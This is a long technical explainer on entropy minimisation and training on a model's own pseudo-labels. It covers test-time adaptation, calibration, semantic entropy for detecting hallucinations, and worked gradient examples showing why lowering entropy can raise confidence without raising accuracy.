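# Minimising predictive entropy at inference, and what goes wrong when a model trains on its own labels

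## Background: predictions, entropy and labels

Entropy minimisation trains a machine-learning model on unlabelled inputs. It pushes the model towards more confident predictions, whatever they are, on the reasoning that confident predictions tend to be correct. Researchers proposed it in 2004 as a way to get more out of a small set of labelled examples. Since 2020 they have also applied it to deployed models, which adapt to the inputs they receive, and since 2025 to large language models. It belongs to a wider family of methods that use a model's own outputs in place of answers from a person or a checking program. These methods sometimes raise accuracy considerably, but they can also leave a model worse than before and more confident.

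### From scores to probabilities

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Given a photograph of an animal, a classifier might compute one score each for cat, dog and fox. These raw scores are the logits, and they can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results:

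p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose the logits are 1.79 for cat, 1.10 for dog and 0 for fox. Their exponentials are about 6, 3 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These probabilities are the model's predictive distribution for that photograph. The class with the highest probability is the prediction, and its probability is the model's confidence. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling all three widens the gaps, so cat remains the prediction but its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.78.

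A language model does the same with many more classes. Its classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its input is the text so far. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a model given "The capital of Germany is" should assign the highest probability to "Berlin", a much lower one to "Bonn" and a still lower one to "Paris". To write a longer text, the system picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). An answer of 500 tokens therefore has 500 predictive distributions, and the model may be nearly certain about most of the tokens and undecided about a few.

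### Entropy

Predictive entropy measures how spread out a predictive distribution is. The formula is

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the photograph above the sum is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30, which gives 0.90 nats. A near-certain prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of only 0.11 nats. The lowest possible value is zero, when one class holds all the probability. With three classes the highest is log 3, about 1.10 nats, when each class holds a third. For a language model's answer, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, take the entropy at every token and average.

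The entropy formula does not use the true class. A prediction that puts 0.98 on fox has an entropy of 0.11 nats whether the animal is a fox or a cat. We can therefore compute entropy on unlabelled inputs, but its independence from the true class also causes most of the trouble with using it as a training signal.

### Training with labels

In ordinary supervised training, a person or some other trusted source has attached the right answer, the label, to each example. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. If the label on the photograph is cat, the loss is −log 0.6, or 0.51. If it is dog, the loss is 1.20, and if it is fox, 2.30. The entropy is the average of these three losses, weighted by the model's own probabilities, so it equals the average loss the model would incur if the true labels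 followed those probabilities exactly.

Training lowers the loss by gradient steps. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) increases. A gradient step moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss. With respect to the logits, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the predicted probabilities minus the target. If the label is dog, the target is (0, 1, 0) and the gradient is (0.6, −0.7, 0.1). A step of size 0.5 applied directly to the logits lowers the score for cat, raises the score for dog, and increases the probability of dog from 0.30 to 0.44. In a real network, the step changes the parameters that produce the logits, and every input shares those parameters. Training on one photograph therefore changes the predictions for others, so the model can generalise, but a bad training target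 can also make its other predictions worse.

Language models learn in the same way from ordinary text, where the label at each position is the next token. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes how softmax turns each logit vector into a next-token distribution, and how training minimises the cross-entropy between those distributions and the tokens in the collected text.

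Expected cross-entropy reaches its minimum only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). A model at that minimum would be calibrated, meaning that its confidence would match its accuracy. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 would be right. A calibrated model need not be accurate. On a collection that is half cats and half dogs, a classifier that answers "cat, 0.5" to every picture is perfectly calibrated but useless. Researchers commonly measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They compute it by grouping predictions into bins of similar confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size.

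Inference is the use of a model after training. By convention, its parameters are then fixed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "train-then-infer" paradigm and contrasts it with systems that keep changing after deployment.

### Distribution shift, and why the labels are missing

A fixed model works best on inputs that resemble its training data. A difference between the training data and the data the model is used on is called a distribution shift. Corrupted photographs are the standard example. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) uses programs to corrupt the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in 15 ways. The corruptions imitate effects such as the grain of low-light photographs, blur from a moving camera,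 frost on the lens and fog. Each is applied at five strengths, giving 75 corrupted versions of the validation set, known as ImageNet-C.

People still recognise most of these pictures, but classifiers have more difficulty. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, misclassified 23.9% of the clean photographs. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) report that a network of the same design misclassified 49.9% of the corrupted ones, even after they had re-estimated some of its internal statistics to suit the damaged pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that the extra error due to corruption, measured relative to a common baseline, had barely shrunk between AlexNet, a 2012 network with a clean error of 43.5%, and the much more accurate ResNets.

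When a model first encounters shifted data, nobody has yet had the chance to collect and label it for retraining, as Wang and colleagues point out. For example, a car whose camera records the first snow of the winter needs predictions before anyone can gather snowy pictures, annotate them and retrain the network. The original training set may also be unavailable, because its owner withheld it for reasons of privacy or profit, or because it is too large to send with the model. That leaves only the model and a stream of unlabelled inputs.

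ImageNet-C has labels, because adding artificial fog to a photo of a cat doesn't change its label. Nobody has such labels outside the laboratory, so experimenters hide them from the model while it adapts and use them only to score the result.

### Training on a model's own outputs

When no labels are available, a model can train on pseudo-labels, which are targets taken from its own predictions. For the photograph with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the pseudo-label is "cat", and the model trains as though a person had labelled it that way.

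Self-training applies this idea in rounds. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which a classifier first learns from the labelled examples. It then assigns pseudo-labels to the unlabelled inputs on which its confidence passes a threshold, and a new classifier learns from both sets together. The cycle repeats until no remaining input passes the threshold. Selecting inputs this way matters because if the first classifier labelled everything at once, the second would perform no better than the first. But a high threshold relies heavily on confidence scores, which may be skewed because they come from a small labelled sample.

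*A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) defines test-time adaptation as adapting a pre-trained model to unlabelled data during testing, before it makes its predictions. The model can train on pseudo-labels or by minimising its predictive entropy.

For language models, the usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The model samples several answers to a problem, picking each token at random according to its predictive distribution. A reward function gives each answer a number, which in mathematics is typically 1 if the final answer matches a reference solution and 0 if it does not. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in well-rewarded answers and lowers it for the others. Many methods subtract the average reward of the group of answers from each answer's reward.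 If three of eight answers score 1 and five score 0, the average is 0.375, so the three get a weight of 0.625 each and the five get −0.375 each. The reference solution affects training only through the reward, so the same method can run without labels if it uses an intrinsic reward, which comes solely from the model's own probabilities or answers.

### A short history

Self-training is among the oldest ideas in semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. The entropy version dates from 2004, when Grandvalet and Bengio argued in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* that unlabelled inputs can help a classifier only under an assumption that links inputs to labels. They assumed that the classes are well separated, so that few inputs fall in the ambiguous region between them. They built this into training by subtracting a penalty, λ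 times the average entropy on the unlabelled inputs, from the usual score on the labelled ones.

Using the unlabelled data reduced the classifier's average error modestly over 75 simulated two-class problems, from 14.9% to 14.1%. A classifier that had every label averaged 10.4%. Grandvalet and Bengio also built a case in which the assumption fails, with the true boundary running through the middle of each cluster of inputs. The method did no harm there because they chose λ using held-out labelled examples, which led to a value close to zero. Later methods that use no labels lack this safeguard.

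Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, applied the idea to deep neural networks, using the class with the highest predicted probability as the target for each unlabelled picture. Lee argued that this amounts to entropy minimisation, since training towards a target such as (1, 0, 0) concentrates the predicted distribution on one class. On the MNIST handwritten digits, with only 100 labelled examples, pseudo-labels cut the test error from 21.9% to 16.2%. Lee kept the weight on the pseudo-labels at zero early in training and raised it slowly, because too much weight disturbed learning even on the labelled digits.

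In both cases training still relied on labelled data. In 2020 Wang and colleagues introduced Tent, the first method to use entropy as the only training signal at test time, and reduced the error on ImageNet-C from 49.9% to 44.0%. In 2025 researchers applied the same idea to language models. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, by Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, reported gains in mathematics, physics and coding without labelled data, and Prabhudesai and colleagues used negative entropy as an intrinsic reward. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of the technique in this setting, though another team had already noticed the effect and left its analysis for later.

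### The argument

The case for minimising predictive entropy rests on an observed link between confidence and accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that on corrupted images "more confident predictions are all-in-all more correct", and that heavier corruption went with higher entropy. They concluded that certainty could serve as supervision. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that accuracy and confidence also rose together during a language model's training, and inferred that confidence is a natural reward, although it does not guarantee that any single answer is correct.

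1. Among a model's predictions, those with lower entropy are more often correct.
2. Training can lower the entropy of a model's predictions without any labels.
3. So training a model to lower its entropy will make it more often correct.

Step 1 is an empirical claim that may hold for some models and inputs and fail for others. Even where it holds, step 3 does not directly follow. Step 1 compares different predictions by one model with fixed parameters, whereas step 3 is about how predictions change when the parameters are updated. An update can lower the entropy of a wrong prediction by making the model more confident in the same wrong answer. Accuracy rises only if the updates correct more wrong answers than they introduce.

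## Whether low entropy means a correct answer

Wang and colleagues studied the link between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, corrupted in the same ways as those in ImageNet-C. As the corruption grew heavier, entropy and loss rose so closely together that entropy could serve as a rough measure of distribution shift without labels.

Both findings compare groups of inputs. Suppose 5% of the predictions in the lowest-entropy tenth are wrong, compared with 80% in the highest-entropy tenth. A prediction in the lowest-entropy tenth is then probably correct, but one in twenty is wrong, and entropy does not identify which one. Training that lowers entropy reinforces the wrong predictions along with the correct ones.

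### Sharpening a calibrated model

Confidence can also rank predictions correctly while being much too high. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9 and gets 60 right, then makes another 100 with confidence 0.6 and gets 30 right. A calibrated model would have got 90 and 60 right, so this one overstates its accuracy by 30 percentage points at both levels. Its more confident predictions are still more accurate, as the premise requires.

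Dong, Konz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt* that entropy minimisation works when the model is well calibrated and the entropy estimate is accurate, because lower-entropy predictions are then more likely to be correct. They conclude that minimising entropy "results directly in more accurate predictions", but add that nobody can calibrate a model precisely without its training data.

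Lowering a model's entropy need not make its answers more accurate, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the classifier from the previous section predicts cat 0.6, dog 0.3 and fox 0.1 for each of 100 photographs. If those probabilities are exactly right, 60 of the photographs show cats, 30 show dogs and 10 show foxes. Doubling the logits changes the prediction to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy drops from 0.90 to 0.59 nats. The classifier still answers "cat" every time and is still right 60 times, but its confidence now exceeds its accuracy by 18 points, and its average cross-entropy loss on the true labels has risen from 0.90 to 1.02. Sharpening alone can only make a calibrated model's probabilities worse. An update may also change some of the model's answers, and good calibration beforehand does not tell us which ones will change or whether they will improve.

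Dong and colleagues also split the cross-entropy between predictions and truth into the entropy and a divergence that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Only the entropy can be computed without labels, so the method lowers it without tracking the divergence. In the pile of photographs, the entropy falls by 0.30 while the divergence rises from 0 to 0.09. Their total still falls from 0.90 to 0.69 because it averages over the model's own probabilities. The ordinary training loss averages over the true labels, so it can rise while this total falls.

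In practice, adaptation often sharpens a model's prediction without changing its answer. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied four adaptation methods to CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. They tested it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers tend to get them wrong. Between 61% and 90% of the top answers stayed the same, depending on the method. Accuracy on those pictures could not change, but mean confidence rose by 9 to 30 percentage points and expected calibration error by 9 to 20 points. With TDA, a method that reuses stored features of earlier test images, confidence rose by 8.8 points and calibration error by 8.6, so nearly all the added confidence became calibration error. Across datasets and methods, larger drops in entropy went with larger increases in calibration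 error.

Their remedy is to take each prediction that adaptation has sharpened and divide its logits by a number above 1, chosen to restore the entropy it had before adaptation. This does not change the ranking of the classes, so the adapted model keeps whatever accuracy it gained but loses the extra confidence.

### Overconfidence under shift

Amin and Kim (2024), in *The Over-Certainty Phenomenon in Modern UDA Algorithms*, argue that reducing entropy is especially risky on unfamiliar data, where a model should be less certain than usual. One of their tests used Office-Home, which contains pictures of everyday objects in several styles. On the artworks, the unadapted classifier had a calibration error of 0.31. Tent cut the entropy by about a fifth and raised the calibration error to 0.33. T3A, which updates a stored average for each class instead of taking gradient steps, cut the entropy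 to about a quarter of its starting value and raised the calibration error to 0.43. The pattern was the same on clip art and product photographs. Amin and Kim do not claim that adaptation should always raise entropy, since some models start out underconfident and become better calibrated when it falls.

*Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that calibration error tripled when Tent adapted a classifier to small photographs with added random noise. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) found that minimising entropy in CLIP-style models lowered the entropy of both correct and incorrect predictions.

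Low entropy can be misleading partly because the softmax function uses only the gaps between logits. Amin and Kim give an example with two classes. A familiar training image has logits of 8.0 and 7.29, and its prediction has an entropy of 0.92 bits (one bit is 0.69 nats). An unfamiliar image has logits of 0.92 and 0.0002. It hardly resembles either class, but the gap is wider, so its entropy is lower, at 0.86 bits. A method that uses low entropy as a sign of reliability would rate the prediction for the unfamiliar image as more reliable.

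If the shift is severe enough, most predictions are wrong before adaptation starts. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits and tested it on photographs of house numbers, where its error was 71.3%. After Tent adapted it, its error rose to 79.8%.

### Uncertainty in the question itself

A better model would remove some kinds of uncertainty, as the examples so far have assumed, but not all. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the standard term epistemic uncertainty for the kind that more representative data or a more expressive model could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and further learning cannot remove it.

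For a fair coin, the correct prediction is 0.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails, which has the highest possible entropy for two outcomes, 0.69 nats. A model that predicts heads with probability 0.9 has a lower entropy of 0.33 nats, but its expected log loss is 1.20 nats, compared with 0.69 for the even prediction. Any training signal that rewards low entropy here therefore rewards an incorrect prediction.

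Damaged images can also be ambiguous. If noise has wiped out the detail that separates a cat from a fox, a good classifier should divide its probability between them. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024) criticises Tent and related methods for pushing every prediction towards certainty in one class, even on inputs that ideally call for low confidence.

Many questions put to language models have more than one good answer, so entropy alone cannot show whether a model lacks the answer. A model asked to name a river in France should spread its probability over several rivers, and the resulting entropy does not reflect ignorance. *MAQA* (2024), a test built from questions with several right answers, found that uncertainty scores separated right from wrong responses less well on these than on questions with a single answer. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error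 Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that adding a signal for whether a question was ambiguous improved the prediction of errors with every model and dataset tried.

Training can also produce false certainty about chance events even when the reward is sound. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained language models to state the probability of partly random outcomes, and rewarded them according to the probability they had given to what happened. Of three standard reinforcement-learning methods, PPO and RLOO produced well-calibrated models, while GRPO produced highly overconfident ones. The paper traces the difference to a step in which GRPO takes the difference between each answer's reward and its group's average, then divides it by the spread of rewards in the group.

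### Wording and meaning

A language model's entropy also includes uncertainty about phrasing. A model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris", so its probability is spread over several strings of tokens even though it is certain of the answer. An intrinsic reward based on the average entropy per token, such as that of Prabhudesai and colleagues, therefore depends on uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), per-token entropy is also biased by the length of the answer and cannot by itself separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

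Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, addressed the phrasing problem by computing entropy over meanings. Their method samples ten answers to a question and uses another language model to judge whether each answer logically implies the other. Answers that imply each other go into one cluster. The method then adds up the probabilities within each cluster and takes the entropy of the totals:

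SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) log P(c | x)

where c runs over the clusters. A simpler version takes P(c | x) to be the share of sampled answers in the cluster. Suppose ten answers about the capital of France use five wordings, twice each. The entropy over wordings is log 5, or 1.61 nats, while the semantic entropy is zero. Their own example of real uncertainty is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes with a closely related protein variant. If six answers in ten name one variant and four the other, the semantic entropy is 0.67 nats.

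Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on six open models and five sets of questions, on subjects including trivia, biomedicine and arithmetic. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, a real improvement on ordinary entropy's 0.691, but it still ranked the incorrect answer higher in about one pair in five. The clustering also makes mistakes. When asked when a television service launched, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the method counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

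### Entropy during reasoning

Many language models work through a problem in writing before they answer. We can stop the model at any point in that text, sample many completions from there and count the final answers, which gives a predictive distribution over answers rather than tokens. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) ask when a fall in this distribution's entropy means that the model is getting closer to the right answer.

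A low-entropy prediction can be wrong. Suppose that after three lines of reasoning, a model gives probability 0.4 to the correct answer, 12, and probabilities 0.4 and 0.2 to the wrong answers 15 and 20. The entropy is 1.05 nats. The model then makes a mistake in the next line, and the probabilities become 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. The entropy has dropped to 0.39 nats, but the probability of the correct answer is an eighth of what it was.

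The stepwise informativeness assumption rules out this kind of failure on average. For the k-th step of reasoning, let δ_k be the drop in answer entropy, and let Δ*_k be the logarithm of the probability of a valid answer after the step divided by its probability before. The assumption is

E[Δ*_k | δ_k > 0] ≥ ε_k > 0

The assumption is that the log probability of a valid answer rises on average over the steps that make the model more certain, though it may fall on single steps. In the example, Δ* is log(0.05/0.4), or −2.08. If the model had not slipped and had given 12 a probability of 0.9, Δ* would have been +0.81. Because the logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily, steps like this would have to raise the probability of a valid answer about 72% of the time for the assumption to hold.

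Estimating that average at every step would have taken too much computation, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested a related quantity. They used sixteen open-weight models and four problem sets: GSM8K and SVAMP (school arithmetic), ARC (multiple-choice science) and MATH (competition algebra). For each problem they sampled one chain of reasoning, paused it at regular intervals and generated 16 continuations from each pause. They computed the correlation, along the chain, between the entropy of the answers and minus the log probability of the right one. A positive correlation means the right answer tended to gain probability as the entropy fell.

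The result depended heavily on training. Base models, which have learned only to predict the next token in collected text, often showed no link or the reverse of the expected one. On GSM8K the correlation was −0.32 for the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.76 for the instruction-tuned version. For Gemma-2-2B the figures were −0.53 and 0.52. The Qwen2.5 base models were an exception, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.78. Still, a controlled experiment supports the role of training. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues trained the Gemma base model on worked GSM8K solutions, and its correlation on separate test problems went from negative to positive as training proceeded. Shuffling the tokens written so far brought the correlation close to zero in all four models they checked, so the order of the reasoning matters as well.

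The link also failed for most of the smaller models on the hard problems in MATH, where their correlations were near or below zero. The most striking reversal was in a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, whose correlation was 0.80 on GSM8K and −0.77 on MATH. The experimenters attributed this to a mismatch between a problem's difficulty and a model's ability. Their set-up may have contributed, since they limited reasoning to 600 tokens and grouped unreadable answers into one category. A model that repeatedly ran out of tokens would then have low entropy without having given a readable answer. Larger instruction-tuned models kept a positive correlation on MATH, up to 0.73 for Qwen2.5-14B.

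These correlations come from models whose parameters stay fixed, and lowering entropy by training can weaken them. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with rewards for verified correct answers. Before training, the model generally assigned higher probability to its correct responses than to its incorrect ones. Afterwards both probabilities had risen and the gap between them had narrowed. Adding a term that pushed entropy down made this overconfidence worse, and a term that pushed entropy up reduced it. A fall in entropy was also not a dependable sign of progress, even though the rewards were for correct answers. Over the course of training, the correlation between entropy and benchmark score was −0.89 on a coding test, 0.63 on a test of following instructions, and between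 −0.15 and 0.42 on five mathematics tests.

### Confident, systematic errors

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which are arbitrary errors where a different random seed would have produced a different answer. They say it does not help with errors a model makes consistently, for example because its training data repeated a common misconception. When every sampled answer has the same wrong meaning, the answers form one cluster and the semantic entropy is zero. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives the example of a question that a model answered wrongly five times out of five, which made the answer look perfectly reliable.

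In recent tests, wrong answers often had low semantic entropy. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, sampled ten or more answers per question from four models on seven benchmarks, including financial ones. Among questions that a model answered with a fabrication, all its answers fell into one cluster 39% to 99% of the time, depending on the benchmark. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.51 on four of the benchmarks, about chance, and about 0.62 on the other three.

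The clustering caused some of that failure. On two of the benchmarks where clustering did no better than chance, a measure that used graded similarity between the answers reached 0.75 and 0.77. Token probabilities also helped, but not reliably. Where all the answers agreed, token-level uncertainty was typically higher for fabrications than for correct answers on six of the seven benchmarks, but between 21% and 56% of those fabrications had lower token uncertainty than the median correct answer. Each benchmark has only 30 to 200 questions, so the figures are rough.

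Long answers can also contain confident errors that build on earlier ones. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long responses by four Qwen3 models against the web. The model's entropy jumped at the start of a fabrication but fell by half within one token, while its disagreement with a stronger reference model took three to five tokens to halve. Once a false statement is in the text, fluent continuations of it are easy to predict, so the model becomes confident again while building on the mistake. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another than on the first in a run, and the later ones were nearly four times as common.

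A model can be confidently wrong even when it knows the correct answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports high-certainty fabrications that recur across different settings, so random noise can't explain them. *HACK* (2025) tests models on questions they consistently answer correctly when asked directly, and finds that some rewordings lead to a wrong answer with high certainty. In these cases the model can produce a better answer, but the low entropy of the wrong one gives no reason to look for it.

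## How lowering entropy changes a model, and why accuracy can rise

Entropy minimisation trains a model on its current predictions, right or wrong. The gradient of the entropy shows which scores a training step raises and which it lowers.

### The entropy gradient

When the logit z_k rises slightly, softmax increases p_k at the rate p_k(1 − p_k) and decreases every other probability p_j at the rate p_j p_k. Applying these rates to each term of H(p) gives

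∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (log p_k + 1) + p_k Σ_j p_j (log p_j + 1)

The sum on the right equals 1 − H, because the probabilities add up to 1 and Σ p log p is −H. The terms without a logarithm or an H then cancel, leaving

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k (log p_k + H)

For the photograph with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the gradient of the entropy with respect to the logits is −0.232 for cat, +0.092 for dog and +0.140 for fox. Descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit for cat and lowers the other two. A step of size 0.5 on the logits takes the probability of cat from 0.60 to 0.64, dog from 0.30 to 0.27 and fox from 0.10 to 0.09. These changes are the same whichever animal is in the photograph.

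Since H is the average of the losses −log p_k, a descent step raises the logits of classes whose loss is below average, which are those with probability above e^−H. For the photograph that threshold is 0.41, and only cat exceeds it. For a prediction of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) the threshold is 0.39, so dog's logit rises too, but its push is 0.011, compared with 0.125 for cat.

Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, prove that the top class's logit always gains the most. A step of size 1 raises the logit of class k by g_k = p_k(log p_k + H). H is the average of −log p_k over the classes, weighted by p_k, and −log p_k is smallest for the top class, so log p_top + H is positive unless all the probabilities are equal. The gap between the top logit and the logit of any less probable class j then widens. If log p_j + H is zero or negative, class j's logit falls or stays the same while the top logit rises. If log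 p_j + H is positive, both factors of g_j are positive and smaller than those of g_top, so class j's logit rises by less.

Repeated descent steps taken directly on the logits therefore never change the model's answer. As *ZeroSiam* (2025) points out, each step raises the largest logit whether or not it belongs to the true label. Training with a real label can change the answer. In the earlier example, one step towards "dog" took that class from 0.30 to 0.44, and a few more would have changed the prediction.

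### How one input can correct another

In practice accuracy often does rise, so the corrections must come from changes to the network's parameters, which all inputs share. These parameters also link the scores of a single input to one another, so a step computed from one image can occasionally change the answer for that image. Wang and colleagues note that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to give all the probability to the most probable class. Their method, Tent, therefore lowers the average entropy of a whole batch through parameters that the batch shares.

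A small example shows how sharing can help. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs with a single score s, the cat logit minus the dog logit, so a positive score means cat. By the gradient formula, descent changes s in proportion to p(1 − p)s, where p is the probability of cat. This moves scores away from zero, with the strongest push on those of moderate size.

Suppose fog has raised all the scores, so that a cat gets +4, one dog gets +0.2 and another dog gets −1. The classifier is wrong about the dog at +0.2. The only adjustable parameter is a shift b, which the classifier adds to every score. The three photographs push b by +0.07, +0.05 and −0.20, a total of −0.08, so b falls. Once it has fallen by more than 0.2, the classifier gets all three right. On its own, the misclassified dog would have pushed b up and stayed misclassified, but the other dog's downward push is larger than the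 two upward pushes combined.

This correction depends on where the scores start. If thicker fog had put the two dogs at +0.2 and +1, all three pushes would have been positive, and the classifier would have become more confident in labelling all three animals as cats. Even in the favourable case, the total push on b stays negative as b falls, so small steps eventually carry it below −4, and then the classifier labels the cat a dog as well.

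### Hard and soft pseudo-labels

Training on pseudo-labels pushes the logits in a similar way. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the target, so the effect depends on the target. A hard pseudo-label puts all the probability on the top class, while a soft one spreads it over several classes. The table gives the gradient on each logit for the photograph, and gradient descent moves each logit in the opposite direction.

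| Training signal | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | −0.232 | +0.092 | +0.140 |
| Hard pseudo-label (1, 0, 0) | −0.400 | +0.300 | +0.100 |
| Soft pseudo-label, sharpened to (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) | −0.183 | +0.104 | +0.078 |
| Soft pseudo-label equal to the prediction, held fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True label, if the animal is a dog | +0.600 | −0.700 | +0.100 |

The row of zeros arises because the target is a fixed copy of the model's own probabilities. Prediction and target already agree, so the model learns nothing. Entropy is also the cross-entropy between a prediction and itself, but its gradient appears only when the target can change with the model. To train on a soft label, we can therefore either include the target's dependence on the parameters when computing the gradient, which gives entropy minimisation, or sharpen the target first and then hold it fixed.

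Training on hard pseudo-labels and minimising entropy differ most on uncertain inputs. For a near-uniform prediction of (0.36, 0.34, 0.30), a hard pseudo-label pushes the top logit up by 0.64, while entropy minimisation pushes it up by 0.027, about 24 times less. Hard pseudo-labels push hardest when the model is least certain, which is one reason self-training needs a confidence threshold.

Both signals fade when the model is nearly certain. Liang and colleagues describe SLR+IT, which replaces cross-entropy with a likelihood-ratio loss so that the gradient does not vanish for highly confident predictions.

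### Matching the loss to the training

Goyal, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Conjugate Pseudo-labels*, searched automatically for the best adaptation loss. Their loss was a second neural network that took the classifier's logits and returned a number, and the classifier adapted by lowering that number. They trained this second network with true labels so that the adapted classifier would make fewer mistakes. They searched using four kinds of corruption on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on the 15 standard ones.

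The learned loss gave an error of 12.35%, against 13.14% for Tent. Although it could have taken almost any shape, it closely matched a constant multiple of entropy, computed after dividing the logits by another constant. Adapting with that formula instead of the network gave 12.32%. For a classifier trained with squared loss (half the squared distance between the scores and the target), the learned loss instead resembled the negative square of the scores and gave an error of 13.48%, against 14.57% for entropy.

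Their explanation starts from the form that many training losses share:

L(h, y) = f(h) − y · h

where h is the vector of scores and y is the target. For cross-entropy, f(h) is log Σ exp(h_i). In the photograph f is log 10, or 2.30, and the score for cat is 1.79, so the loss for the label "cat" is 0.51, as before.

Training lowers this loss until, for each training example, h is close to its best value. At the best value, the gradient of f at h equals y. A well-trained model's scores therefore contain an estimate of the label, ∇f(h), which Goyal and colleagues call the conjugate pseudo-label. (The name comes from the convex conjugate, the mathematical function that describes the minimum.) Putting this estimate in place of y gives a loss that needs no labels:

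L_conj(h) = f(h) − ∇f(h) · h

For cross-entropy, ∇f(h) is the vector of softmax probabilities, and the loss is their entropy. For the photograph, the loss is 2.30 − (0.6 × 1.79 + 0.3 × 1.10) = 0.90 nats. For squared loss, f(h) is ½‖h‖², the pseudo-label is h itself, and the loss is −½‖h‖². The search had found these same two shapes.

The recipe also covers less common losses such as PolyLoss, which adds ε(1 − p) to cross-entropy, where p is the probability of the right class. If ε is 1, the conjugate pseudo-label for the photograph is (0.54, 0.33, 0.13), a little flatter than the prediction. On classifiers trained with PolyLoss, Goyal and colleagues' loss outperformed entropy.

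This result identifies the loss that fits a given model, but it does not show that lowering the loss will help. Goyal and colleagues call the argument informal, and it requires the trained parameters to be a reasonable approximation to the best ones for the shifted data. If the shift is too large, ∇f(h) is no longer a good estimate of the label. Their method also divides the logits by a constant tuned on held-out validation data, which they acknowledge a fully unsupervised method would have to guess.

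*Towards Understanding GD with Hard and Conjugate Pseudo-labels for Test-Time Adaptation* (Wang and Wibisono, 2022) proves more in a simpler setting. Inputs from two classes, labelled +1 and −1, form round clouds centred at μ and −μ. The classifier predicts the label of an input x as the sign of w · x, and the best vector w points in the direction of μ. Adaptation updates w on one unlabelled input at a time.

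With squared loss, conjugate labels bring w as close to the right direction as desired, but hard labels do not. The proof that hard labels fail assumes clouds with no spread. A hard label is +1 or −1, so the updates stop once the scores reach those values. At that point the part of w along μ is 1/‖μ‖, and any error in the other directions is as large as at the start. The conjugate loss instead keeps lengthening w along μ until that error is negligible by comparison. With logistic or exponential loss, both kinds of label reach the right direction, though slowly.

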